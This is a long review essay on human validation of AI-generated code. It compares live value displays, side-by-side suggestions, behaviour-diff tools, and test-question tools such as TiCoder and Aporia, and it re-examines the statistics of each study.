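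Here is how much the choice of measure matters:

| What counts as a failure | Run button | Live display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong code in the two-letter task | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.206 |
| Running out of time while validating in the pandas task | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.206 |
| Either of these, counted by person | 5 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.03 |
| Confidence that did not match correctness, counted by person | 6 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.009 |

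Only the first two p-values appear in the published paper; the others come from applying the same test to its counts and to those of the earlier version. The confidence measure is the strictest, because a participant who submitted correct code but felt unsure about it is counted as misjudging it. Ferdowsi and colleagues replaced it with an analysis of the recordings, which weakened their result, so they evidently didn't choose the measure most favourable to the display.

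Small changes in classification have a large effect on this result. For the pandas task, the earlier version of the paper reports two timeouts without the display, but the published version reports three. If the third person failed nothing else, leaving them out would reduce the number of people who failed from five to four and raise p from 0.03 to 0.08.

The failures are more persuasive than the p-values. They all occurred without the live display, and the recordings show people struggling with the steps that such a display removes. It is therefore plausible that the display helped, but 17 people are too few to estimate how often it would help or by how much.

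The conditions also favoured the display because the researchers supplied a test string that contained a tie, so its users only had to look at the right values. At work, a programmer has to think of such an input first. Far better models have replaced text-davinci-003, and they make fewer mistakes on short functions like these. This matters less than it might seem, because participants were judging fixed pieces of code, and a fault of this kind is as easy or hard to see whichever model wrote it.

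### Research since LEAP

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the LEAP experiment or another controlled comparison of how accurately people judge AI suggestions with and without a live display of values. The closest recent work on live programming is *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026), which presents a live display for shell scripts, short programs that often move, rename or delete files. The prototype runs each script in a sandbox, a simulated copy of the file system, to protect the user's real files from mistakes, but this protection is incomplete.

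Seven experienced users tried ShellVis, and all of them gave its line-by-line feedback the highest rating for helpfulness. They had nothing to compare it with. They were not allowed to use AI assistants, but one task began with the sort of faulty code an assistant might produce, a script that deleted the folders of users named in a list and could go wrong if the list contained a blank line. Several participants thought ShellVis would be good for checking an assistant's work, and one expected to use assistants more if mistakes became harmless. Horowitz and Heer cite the LEAP results as encouraging but say that using ShellVis to check AI-generated code needs further study. Participants also noticed that they could miss something odd in a loop, because ShellVis shows one pass at a time, with a slider to move between passes. This is less of a problem in Projection Boxes, which lists the passes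 in rows.

A much larger study, *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026), gave students in introductory courses either narrated animations of a running program or written explanations of the same steps. At Delft University of Technology, the 151 students did better with the animations on exercises immediately afterwards, mainly because of one topic, while-loops. Among 961 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga there was no overall difference, and the animations did not improve exam results at either university. These students were watching prepared videos and learning to program, so the study is only indirect evidence about validation. But it fits the older experiments, in which seeing a program's steps helped with some tasks but not others.

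Other researchers have turned to coding agents, where programmers often need to inspect something other than a single function. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of agent traces with 20 people. They answered questions about an agent's actions faster and more accurately with the display than with ordinary logs. The display shows the agent's steps, but not the values inside the program it wrote. Polikarpova's group has moved in a similar direction. Its latest tool prompts programmers to settle design decisions and links those decisions to the code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares this tool with the coding agent Claude Code.

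## Does seeing several suggestions side by side help?

Everyone in the LEAP experiment had five suggestions to choose from, whether or not they had the live display, so the results cannot show whether five are better than one. Most of the evidence on that question is indirect and comes from programmers' remarks about working with several suggestions, tools that help people compare programs, and platforms where people vote for the better of two.

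Some assistants show several suggestions at once. In the version of Copilot that Barke and colleagues studied, pressing Ctrl+Enter opened a separate pane with up to ten suggestions, and programmers copied what they wanted into their own file. LEAP's panel lists five next to the code. Other assistants show one at a time, with buttons for moving to the next, which takes up less of the screen but makes people compare from memory.

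Two research tools each show the user two candidates at once. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for Visual Studio Code that stacks two completions at the cursor. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that runs two programs and displays the results next to each other, such as two working web pages. People can also compare coding agents' whole attempts at the same job, though that gives them far more to look through.

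### More ideas, and more to read

In the LEAP experiment, five of the 17 participants said that seeing several suggestions at once was useful. P9 got different ideas from them, and P14 said they "gave points of comparison that were useful". But four of the nine participants without the live display found the suggestions hard to tell apart. P7 called them "all almost the same thing", and P15 said the tool did not really help with choosing. A list can be a good source of ideas and still be hard to choose from, and P17 made both kinds of remark.

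In Ferdowsi and colleagues' study, two of the eight people with the live display, P1 and P16, said it helped them choose between suggestions. These are all comments that people happened to make, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each opinion was.

The programmers in Barke and colleagues' study often used Copilot's pane to find pieces of code. P18 had forgotten how to create a hash map in Java and copied only the line that did it. P2 combined pieces of several suggestions, and P12 used the pane much like a search engine. This is a benefit of having several suggestions, but it is separate from validation, because a program assembled from several suggestions is a new program that still has to be checked.

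Five of the 20 participants disliked the pane because it added to their mental load. P6 wanted to see code where it would go, as LEAP's Preview button later allowed. P13 spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed and asked for a feature to highlight this. Participants also gave the suggestions unequal attention. P2 studied the first one closely and skimmed the rest, while P18 believed the top one must be closest to what they wanted. A list of ten may therefore get little more scrutiny than a single suggestion.

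Some participants took repetition as a sign that the code was right. P5, who had never used Python's library for network connections, saw several suggestions call the same method and felt "pretty confident" about accepting one. This is reasonable up to a point, since a made-up method name would probably vary between suggestions. But suggestions from the same model are not independent, so a mistake common in the code it was trained on is likely to appear in most of them. Agreement also doesn't help when every suggestion is wrong, as in LEAP's two-letter task.

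Disagreement between suggestions is more informative than agreement. If a task has only one right answer and two suggestions give different answers, at least one is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing the right answer. Software can make the same comparison. DiffCodeGen, the tool in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups those that behave alike, and uses this consensus to select one. The consensus can still be wrong if most candidates share a fault.

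### Comparing text and comparing behaviour

P13 asked for a comparison of the text. Programmers have long had tools that highlight the lines on which two files differ, but these can mislead them about how the code behaves. Two suggestions with hardly a line in common can return the same result for every input, while a difference of one character can change the result.

The earlier two-letter program shows how little text it takes. In line 8, one suggestion might use "greater than" and another "greater than or equal to". On "ctagctag", the variable `best` would then change as follows during the second loop:

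| Pass | Pair | `best` with > | `best` with >= |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ct | ct | ct |
| 1 | ta | ct | ta |
| 2 | ag | ct | ag |
| 3 | gc | ct | ag |

The two programs return ct and ag, so anyone who runs both learns that something is wrong. They may still keep the second program, which returns the right answer only by luck. The table gives them a better chance of noticing that both programs are faulty, because it shows where they first differ. In pass 1, one keeps ct and the other replaces it with ta, and neither choice is based on alphabetical order.

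A tool can find this point automatically. In *TraceDiff* (Suzuki, Soares and colleagues, 2017), the researchers built a system for students who had submitted a faulty program for a course exercise. It works in four steps:

1. A repair tool that has learned from earlier students' corrections tries small changes to the program until it passes the teacher's tests.
2. The system runs the faulty and the repaired versions and records a program trace of each.
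3. For every variable, function call and returned value, it lines up the two sequences of values and hides those that are identical.
4. It shows the remaining steps side by side and highlights the first one at which the values differ.

The system lines up values by their order, because the two versions may run different lines or repeat a loop a different number of times. In one of the examples, a student's program should add up the numbers from 1 to 5 but adds each number to itself instead of to the running total. These are the values of `total`:

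```
Faulty version:    0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10
Repaired version:  0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15
```

The first difference is at the second value, which is 2 in one version and 1 in the other. With a slider, the student can replace these numbers with the calculations that produced them, add(1, 1) and add(0, 1), and see that the first argument is the problem. The fourth value happens to be 6 in both versions, so someone who tested the program by adding the numbers from 1 to 3 would have seen the right answer, even though the traces differ at the first addition.

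Suzuki and colleagues tested TraceDiff with 17 students, who each tried to repair two faulty programs with it and two with Python Tutor, a widely used tool that shows one program's run step by step. The students found 82.4% of the bugs with TraceDiff and 76.5% with Python Tutor. Their repairs succeeded 70.1% of the time with TraceDiff and 61.8% with Python Tutor. Neither difference was significant, and the average times were almost the same. As with the live displays in the previous section, the students' preference for the tool was much clearer than its benefit. Eleven thought TraceDiff was more valuable for finding and fixing bugs, and only one preferred Python Tutor.

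One of the six faulty programs, which applied two functions in the wrong order, was an exception. Five of the nine students who had TraceDiff repaired it, compared with none of the eight who had Python Tutor. That difference would be statistically significant on its own (p is about 0.03), but the researchers singled out this program after seeing the results. Some students also submitted incomplete repairs because they guessed at the whole problem from the single point of difference that TraceDiff highlights.

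TraceDiff has two advantages that a person choosing between AI suggestions lacks. One of its two programs passes the teacher's tests, so a difference between them points to a mistake in the other. When two AI suggestions differ, the person still has to work out which is right, or whether either is. TraceDiff's two programs are also nearly identical, so their variables correspond. One AI suggestion might count pairs in a loop while another calls a single library function, and then there may be little to compare except the final output.

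Hiding what the programs have in common can also hide useful information. In the two-letter example, `counts` takes the same values in both programs, so TraceDiff's filter would remove it, even though it is the variable that shows the tie. Comparing programs draws attention to faults that only some of them have, so finding a fault they all share requires checking them against the task.

The best evidence for comparing behaviour comes from automated program repair, in which software proposes many small changes, or patches, to fix a known bug. The patches all modify the same program, so its runtime values can be compared across them. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents iFix, which shows these values in a table. Each row is a variable or expression, one column holds its value in the faulty program, and the other columns hold its value under each patch. Colours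 mark the values that differ. Since a repair tool can produce dozens of patches that pass every test, iFix also groups similar patches and shows a few varied ones first.

Their example is a statistical function that returns a wrong result for large samples. Thirty-three patches pass all the tests, but most do so by luck. The table shows that the faulty program tries to take the square root of a negative number, and that the number is positive in the patched versions. The program gets this number by multiplying positive numbers, so the programmer realises that the product has become too large for its variable's type. The programmer can work out the cause of the bug from the values, but has to read the patches to choose the one that changes only that type, because many of the wrong ones also make the number positive.

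In a study with 28 participants, people finished 36% faster with iFix than when they inspected patches by hand, and their success rate was 40% higher. People were also 33% faster with iFix than with a tool that narrows down the patches by asking the user questions, but their success rate was only 8% higher. These figures are for iFix as a whole, so the grouping of patches may account for part of the benefit. The participants also knew what the bug was supposed to be and had a failing test that demonstrated it, whereas people validating new code usually don't have that information.

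### Choices inside one program

The group behind LEAP later presented alternatives differently, in an assistant called HiLDe (short for Human-in-the-Loop Decoding) that shows one program and offers choices at a few points inside it. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is possible because a language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. An ordinary assistant shows only the tokens the model ended up with, while HiLDe lets the user see some of the others.

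Suppose a programmer asks for code that registers a new user. The suggested code scrambles the password with the function SHA-256 before storing it, so that a thief who copies the database can't read the password directly. HiLDe highlights the function's name, and clicking on it opens a list of alternatives with short explanations. One alternative is scrypt, which uses a lot of memory to make guessing passwords harder. If the programmer picks scrypt, the model rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

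Deciding what to highlight is the hard part, because the model's own uncertainty is a poor guide. Uncertainty can be high between two variable names, where the choice hardly matters, and very low for a popular function that is insecure. HiLDe therefore uses a second model to assess whether each alternative would significantly change the program, and combines that assessment with the first model's uncertainty, which leaves only a handful of highlights.

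Eighteen programmers each completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with a baseline assistant. The baseline used the same code-writing model but offered up to five complete alternatives, one at a time. The researchers chose tasks for which the model tended to write insecure code, and did not tell participants to focus on security. Participants' code averaged 2.67 security vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the baseline, a reduction of 31% (p = 0.01). Participants deliberately repaired a vulnerability 42 times, and 71% of those repairs were with HiLDe.

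A display of runtime values would probably not have revealed many of these vulnerabilities, because code can work normally despite them. For example, users can still log in when their passwords are weakly protected. The code passed the researchers' basic tests in 70 of the 72 attempts.

Participants had trouble using the baseline's five alternatives, which often barely differed. P5 found that the logic was the same in each and only the format changed, which tends to happen when a model is confident about its answer. When the alternatives did differ, people struggled to see how. P19, who had used HiLDe first, missed having its explanations and needed time to find what had changed. People who saw a difference did not always know what it meant. P21 chose a safer function for reading a file but admitted not knowing why it was safer. P13 looked at alternatives that included secure ways of reading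 a user's input but accepted an insecure one.

Five participants also assumed that a pattern was correct because it kept appearing in the alternatives, the same inference that Barke and colleagues had observed. P21 thought one such pattern was "the only true way to do this". Here the inference was harmful because the model repeated insecure patterns common in its training code.

The experiment does not show that offering choices inside a program is generally better than offering whole alternatives, because HiLDe also gave people explanations, highlighting and a wider range of options. In the password task, all the solutions written with the baseline gave passwords weak protection, but the baseline had only suggested SHA-256, so people could not have found scrypt by comparing its suggestions. The researchers had also tuned HiLDe slightly towards security decisions. A fairer test of the layout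 would give the baseline five deliberately varied alternatives and explain how they differ.

HiLDe's users also depended on what its lists contained. One task required code that reads files only from a permitted folder. Many HiLDe users selected an alternative that blocked the simplest way out of the folder, but none blocked a subtler one, in which a link inside the folder points to a file elsewhere. One person using the baseline blocked it after consulting the documentation. This is only one case, but choosing the best option on a list may make people less likely to ask whether the list is complete.

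People spent an average of 76 seconds on a HiLDe suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds for the baseline. Their ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly between the two, though three people found HiLDe's highlighting or extra options overwhelming at times. Choosing an alternative also caused the model to rewrite the code after it, which could undo choices the person had already made there. Aporia, the group's later tool for working with coding agents, keeps a lasting record of decisions that the programmer can revoke, according to Polikarpova's slides.

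### Voting on pairs of programs

Researchers can also use side-by-side displays to measure which AI models write code that people prefer. Over three months, Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people who used Copilot Arena. Accepting one of the two completions counted as a vote for the model that wrote it, and people could reject both by continuing to type. The sample is much larger than in any of the experiments on validation, and everyone was using the tool for their own work.

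But people chose the top completion 86% of the time. The extension put the completions in random order, so a preference for better code could not produce this result. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that some voters would have chosen the top completion whichever one it was, and that the rest would have chosen the same code in either position. The second group's votes should split evenly between top and bottom:

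```
share who always choose the top = t
t + (1 - t) / 2 = 0.86
t = 0.72
```

On these assumptions, position decided nearly three quarters of the votes. The calculation leaves out people who would have voted only if the completions were in one particular order. These people, such as those who accept the top completion if it is good enough and otherwise keep typing, also aren't comparing two pieces of code.

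Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab by reflex. Voters took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion and nine to choose the bottom one, so few can have been acting on reflex. When the two completions were more alike, voters who chose the bottom one took longer, as one would expect if they were looking for differences, but voters who chose the top one did not. Most likely, many people read the top completion, found it acceptable and moved on, and it was mostly those who chose the bottom one who compared the two. This is sensible in the middle of a job, but it means that showing two suggestions doesn't ensure that people compare them.

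Speed had a smaller effect. People were less likely to accept either completion when the two took longer to arrive. The extension showed them only once both were ready, so a fast model could not win by appearing first. Longer completions won somewhat more often than shorter ones, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote them.

Random ordering prevents the position effect from favouring any one model, so the votes can still rank models, though each vote carries less information. There is some evidence that the votes reflect the code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had other people judge 30 pairs of completions from Copilot Arena, and the majority agreed with the original voter on 83.3% of them. That is more than one would expect if position had decided most of those votes, but 30 pairs are too few to be sure.

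The same researchers asked 13 AI models to predict the votes. Many of the models also had a strong position bias, meaning they often changed their answer when the order of the two completions was reversed. The models gave more weight than the human voters did to whether the code did what it was meant to do, and less to whether it was clear. People's votes therefore measure something broader than correctness. A vote also only compares two completions, so the winner may still be wrong.

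Copilot Arena's users voted on code they had not yet run. On BigCodeArena, people could run both programs, use them and edit the code before choosing the better one, a tie or "both bad". Like Copilot Arena, the site showed neither program until both were ready. It collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which someone had run the code.

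Zhuo and colleagues then gave 15 AI models the same pairs and measured how often each model's verdict matched the human vote. Each model judged the pairs once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as error messages or screenshots. Thirteen models matched the votes more often with the results. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 56.7% to 62.3%, and its largest gain was on programs that draw diagrams, from 55.0% to 71.8%. The two exceptions belonged to the same model family, and the larger one, InternVL3-78B, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The researchers suggest that some models are not robust enough to use images and text together.

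These results do not test the paper's claim that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. The voters had seen the programs run, so an AI judge that is also shown the results has more of the information they had. It should therefore match their votes more often, even if running the programs made the voters' judgements worse. For example, people who looked at a web page without trying its form could vote for a handsome page whose form is broken, and a model given a screenshot might well choose the same page.

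No group on BigCodeArena voted without running the programs, so the votes can't be used to tell whether running them improves human judgement. The votes also can't be checked against an independent standard of correctness, because people could ask for anything and only they knew what they wanted. To test the effect of running the programs, researchers would have to show some voters only the code and others the running programs, using pairs whose faults the researchers already knew.

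## Can a few test questions sort the suggestions?

To compare how several suggestions behave, a person needs an input for which their outputs differ, called a *distinguishing test*. Software can look for one by running every suggestion on many inputs. Once the person picks the right output, the software can discard the suggestions that return anything else.

Suppose an assistant offers three programs for the earlier two-letter task, and they differ only in how they resolve ties:

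| Input | First in the string wins | Last in the string wins | First in the alphabet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ctag | ct | ag | ag |
| agct | ag | ct | ag |

All the pairs in these strings occur once, so the right answer is ag both times. Asking about "ctag" eliminates the first program, and asking about "agct" eliminates the second. Asking about "aaaa" would eliminate none, because all three programs return aa. The person still has to remember the rule about ties, but doesn't have to read the code or think of a string that contains a tie.

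### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The best-studied tool of this kind is TiCoder, from Microsoft Research, which Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. The idea comes from programming by example, where software writes a program from sample inputs and outputs. Tools in that field usually find distinguishing inputs by logical analysis, which works for small specialised languages but not for ordinary Python. TiCoder has a language model propose the tests instead:

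1. The model writes a batch of suggestions and a batch of tests, each consisting of an input and a claimed output.
2. TiCoder runs the suggestions on the test inputs. It also creates extra tests by replacing the claimed outputs with those the suggestions return.
3. It scores each test by how evenly the test divides the suggestions, and shows the user the one with the highest score.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined". The last is for inputs the function was never meant to handle, such as a negative number for a square root.
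5. After a yes, TiCoder discards every suggestion that fails the test. After a no, it discards every suggestion that passes. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to a set number of questions. Then it lists the surviving suggestions, along with the tests the user approved, which can later catch mistakes when someone changes the code.

The score compares the number of suggestions that pass a test with the number that fail it:

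```
score = smaller group / larger group
share removed, at worst = score / (1 + score)
```

A score of 1 means an even split, so either answer removes half the suggestions. With a score of 1/2, either answer removes at least a third. A score of 0 means all the suggestions behave alike. If every split were perfectly even, seven questions would be enough to single out one suggestion among a hundred.

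Lahiri and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return True only if a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Suggestion C is correct. A wrongly allows a capital at the start, and both A and B allow more than two runs. Here is a version of their example:

| Test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aa_bb" gives True | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
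| "aa_bb_cc" gives True | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives True | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

Suppose TiCoder's first question is about "Aa_bb". The user says no, which removes A. Of the two remaining suggestions, B passes the "aa_bb_cc" test and C fails it, so that test now has a score of 1. The user says no to that test too, which removes B and leaves C.

If TiCoder had started with "aa_bb_cc", a single "no" would have removed both A and B. The two tests have the same score because the score measures only how a test splits the suggestions, and TiCoder can't predict the user's answer.

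Before the user answers anything, A passes three tests, B two and C one, so a tool that relied only on the model's tests would recommend A. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier systems, AlphaCode and CodeT, that group suggestions by which generated tests they pass. CodeT favours both suggestions that pass many tests and tests that many suggestions pass. This takes no effort from the user, but it can fail when the model makes the same mistake in its code and its tests.

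*ClarifyGPT* (2023) also groups suggestions by their outputs, but treats any disagreement as a sign that the request was ambiguous. It takes one suggestion from each group and has the model write a clarifying question based on the differences.

Some of TiCoder's questions don't eliminate any suggestions. In one benchmark problem, the top-ranked test passed an empty list to a function that counts zeros. Of 80 suggestions, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score, so this test scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the correct answer is "undefined", which removes no suggestions.

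Fakhoury and colleagues studied two versions of the tool. In the yes/no version, the user only accepts or rejects the claimed output. In the other, the user supplies the right output, which can eliminate more suggestions. If the claimed output is 3 and the right one is 0, answering no removes only the suggestions that return 3, while supplying 0 also removes those that return 1 or 5. But the user has to work out the right output, which can be hard when it is a large table or a change to stored data.

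### Do the questions help people choose?

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers. The study lists nine of them as academics, although Lahiri (2026) describes all 15 as professional developers in *Intent Formalization*, a call for much more research on turning people's intentions into checkable statements.

Each participant was to do three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. The tasks were the underscore task, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and finding the largest product of a run of increasing numbers. Each task came with five fixed suggestions, drawn from GPT-3.5 and the benchmark's solutions, and exactly one was correct. One assistant listed all five. The other two first asked two test questions and removed the suggestions that conflicted with the answers. Participants could run the code but not edit it, and had 15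 minutes to say which suggestion, if any, was correct.

| | Plain list | Yes/no questions | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct choices | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The yes/no questions significantly improved accuracy over the plain list (p = 0.001), but supplying outputs did not. Both versions significantly reduced workload, measured with five questions from NASA-TLX. The differences in time were not significant.

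If 15 people used each assistant once, every accuracy figure should be a multiple of 1/15. The 0.40 is 6/15, but 0.84 and 0.64 don't fit, and the paper doesn't explain them. They match 11/13 and 11/17 with the extra decimals cut off. The times and workload scores also fit groups of 13 and 17, and adding the 15 sessions for the plain list gives the expected total of 45. The paper also reports that people who supplied outputs split evenly on one question, but a balanced design would produce groups of five, an odd number that can't split evenly. Most likely, two sessions meant for the yes/no version ended up in the group that supplied outputs.

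On that reading, people chose correctly in 11 of 13 sessions with yes/no questions and 11 of 17 sessions where they were asked for outputs. Fisher's exact test gives a p of about 0.02 for yes/no questions against the plain list. This is a rough check because it ignores that the same people used several assistants. The difference between the two kinds of question could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.4), so the study does not establish that yes/no questions are better than asking for outputs.

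Removing wrong suggestions also makes guessing easier. People who answered the questions correctly had three or four suggestions left, so a random pick would be right between a quarter and a third of the time, compared with a fifth for the plain list. To see how much this could explain, suppose that some people with the plain list knew the answer and the rest guessed:

```
share who knew the answer = k
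k + (1 - k) / 5 = 0.40, so k = 0.25

with four suggestions left:  0.25 + 0.75 / 4 = 0.44
with three suggestions left: 0.25 + 0.75 / 3 = 0.50
```

Easier guessing would therefore raise accuracy from 0.40 to at most 0.50, well short of 0.84. Easier guessing could explain more of the improvement seen when outputs were supplied. Removing suggestions would help more than calculated here if the questions eliminated the most tempting wrong ones.

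The questions may also have helped people understand the task. Several people with the plain list had trouble understanding "increasing contiguous subsequence", and one had to make up an example before they could ask about it properly. The researchers answered questions but avoided giving examples, whereas the other two assistants provided them automatically. People who write their own requests already know what they want, so they might gain less, though an example can make them notice a case they hadn't considered. Participants could also run the suggestions on the test inputs, which gave them a starting point for their own checks. The study can't separate these benefits from the benefit of a shorter list.

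### What happens when the user is wrong?

If the user answers a question incorrectly, TiCoder discards the correct program. In the missing-number task, numbering starts from 0, so the right output for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the claimed output accepted it. When people had to supply the output themselves, half of them wrote 3, the first number skipped within the list. That left them with no correct suggestions, so the only right response was to say that none was correct.

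The users who accepted 0 may have worked out the answer or just agreed with a plausible claim. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have accepted a claimed output of 3. But in the underscore task, everyone who got yes/no questions rejected the false claim that "Hello_world" should give True.

People are much worse at noticing errors in more complicated claims. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Brun and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged postconditions, which are general statements about what a function returns for any input. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function returned the distinct values that two lists have in common. Only 10% of participants caught an incorrect postcondition for it that failed when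 the first list contained a repeated value. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation.

A claim about one short input should be easier to check, because the reader doesn't have to search for a counterexample. Still, a tool that asks yes/no questions should probably ask plenty where the right answer is no, so that people don't get used to agreeing.

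*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Its tool, Socrates, looks for a condition under which many candidate programs behave differently, sorts the programs into at most four groups, and describes what each group does. Each answer applies to every input that meets the condition. For example, one question might be what the program should return when a table has several rows for the same user: one row per user, one per user and date, or all the original rows.

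In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the output for a particular input. The average times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds. The advantage of multiple choice was small for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) and large for image searches (92.3% against 57.8%), where supplying the output meant inspecting photographs and students often overlooked things. The study did not include yes/no questions about single inputs, so it can't show whether they work better than multiple choice.

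Small error rates add up over several questions. If errors are independent and each one eliminates the right program, its chance of surviving is the accuracy multiplied by itself once per question:

| Accuracy per question | Survives 2 questions | Survives 5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | 78% | 54% |
| 64.1% | 41% | 11% |

A tool could reduce this risk by letting people skip questions, an option Fakhoury and colleagues consider essential, or by moving conflicting suggestions down the list instead of deleting them.

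### Results with simulated users

The gains in the same papers are much larger in simulations where every question is answered correctly. Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder on 591 Python problems from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, using each problem's reference solution to answer the questions in place of a user. On MBPP, a single suggestion from GPT-4-32k was correct 67.1% of the time. After one yes/no question, TiCoder's top-ranked suggestion was correct for 81.6% of the problems, and after five for 83.7%. Supplying outputs raised that to 85.8%.

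Averaged over both benchmarks and all seven models in the detailed results, the improvement is 33.5 percentage points when the simulated user supplies outputs and 26.3 points when it answers yes or no. These results don't support the abstract's figure, an average improvement of about 46 points within five questions. Stronger models gained less. On MBPP, supplying outputs improved the small CodeGen2.5-7B by 52 points but GPT-4-turbo by only 16, and 2026 models probably have even less to gain on problems this simple.

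The simulations are more useful for comparing ways of choosing questions. In Lahiri and colleagues' earlier tests with OpenAI's Codex, the top suggestion was correct for 85.9% of the MBPP problems after five questions chosen by score, compared with 71.9% after five chosen at random. On HumanEval, the figures were 84.5% and 57.8%. But asking the user did not always beat automatic ranking. On HumanEval, CodeT reached 58.5% without any questions, while TiCoder's standard version reached 55.3% after one question and overtook CodeT only after a second.

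### When the suggestions all agree

Test questions can't identify a correct suggestion if the list doesn't contain one, and TiCoder can't find a distinguishing test if all the suggestions share one mistake. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that shared mistakes are common when a request leaves something out. With incomplete versions of the MBPP tasks, models settled on a single wrong interpretation in 23% to 55% of cases, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions. ClarifyGPT would treat such a request as clear, because every program returns the same outputs.

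The independent researcher Mitsui (2026) proposes a way around this in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*. The model lists questions that the request leaves open, such as whether a function may reorder the list it receives. For each question, it writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only on that point, and the tool runs them to find an input that gives different results. The user chooses between the two results, and the tool saves the choice as a test for any code the model writes later. Mitsui calls this test a decision pin.

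Mitsui built 40 tasks, each with one deliberately open question. In 37 of the tasks, two models found an input that separated the two interpretations, and the resulting pins captured the intended decision in 85% and 90% of tasks. Ordinary tests were much less reliable. Of 600 test suites that three models generated for the same tasks, 42.7% had no test that could tell the two interpretations apart. No people took part, so it is unknown whether users would choose correctly or tire of the questions. A model asked to list every open point can also produce many that the user doesn't care about.

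### Turning design decisions into tests

Aporia, a tool from Polikarpova's group, applies a similar idea to larger jobs in which a coding agent changes an existing program. It asks the user yes/no questions about the design before the agent writes the code, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and an agent turns each one into a set of tests that check the finished code. Unlike TiCoder, Aporia does not derive its questions from differences between candidate programs, so an answer may not rule anything out.

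*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* reports a study in which 14 programmers each added two features to a web app for managing conference papers, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Both tools used the same model. Afterwards, without access to the code or the app, participants described the rules they thought they had implemented, such as who could see a paper's reviews. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. That is a reduction of about 61%. The paper reports 79%, which comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the order of the tools. One participant believed outsiders could see nothing, but they could open the PDF of any paper.

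These results concern how well people knew what their program did. That is close to validation but not the same, because someone could describe a rule accurately without noticing that it was a bad one. Users also made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, with no significant difference in workload, although one admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

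The tests probably contributed little to this understanding. Participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness but the tests only 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with either tool's tests. One found them too long to check. With both tools, people relied mainly on trying out the app by hand, and five used Aporia's tests to decide what to try. One of them read the test names aloud to work out which page to open next.

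## What can people check who do not read the code?

Many people who get code from an AI assistant can't read it, and others could but choose not to. A sales manager who asks for a new spreadsheet column, or a teacher who asks for a quiz app, usually looks only at the result. They judge the code only by what it does when it runs, so how well they can check it depends on how much of the program's behaviour the interface shows them.

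### Trying out an application

In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by telling an AI what you want, accepting its changes without reading them, and pasting any error message back into the chat. Tools for building applications this way often include a preview, which runs the generated application, displays it in a browser window and reloads it after each change, so the builder can click through it as a user would. Unlike a live display, the preview doesn't show intermediate values.

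Suppose someone builds a booking page for a village hall. The preview shows straight away whether the calendar fits on the screen, whether the "Book" button responds, and whether the program stops with an error message. Other faults leave no mark on the page:

| Fault | What the builder sees | A check that needs no code |
|---|---|---|
| The page never saves bookings permanently | The new booking appears in the list | Reload the page, or open it on another device |
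| Anyone can read everyone's bookings | The builder's own bookings, correctly displayed | Open the page without logging in, or log in as a second person |
| Two people can book the same hour | One booking goes through | Book the same hour from two windows |
| The server obeys commands for which the page has no button | Nothing unusual | None that uses only the page |

The first three checks take about a minute each, but the builder has to think of them. The fourth fault matters because an attacker can bypass the page and send commands directly to the server. Clicking through the application can't show whether the server would refuse them. Rare cases are also easy to miss. A booking system might work all year and fail on the night the clocks go back, when one hour occurs twice.

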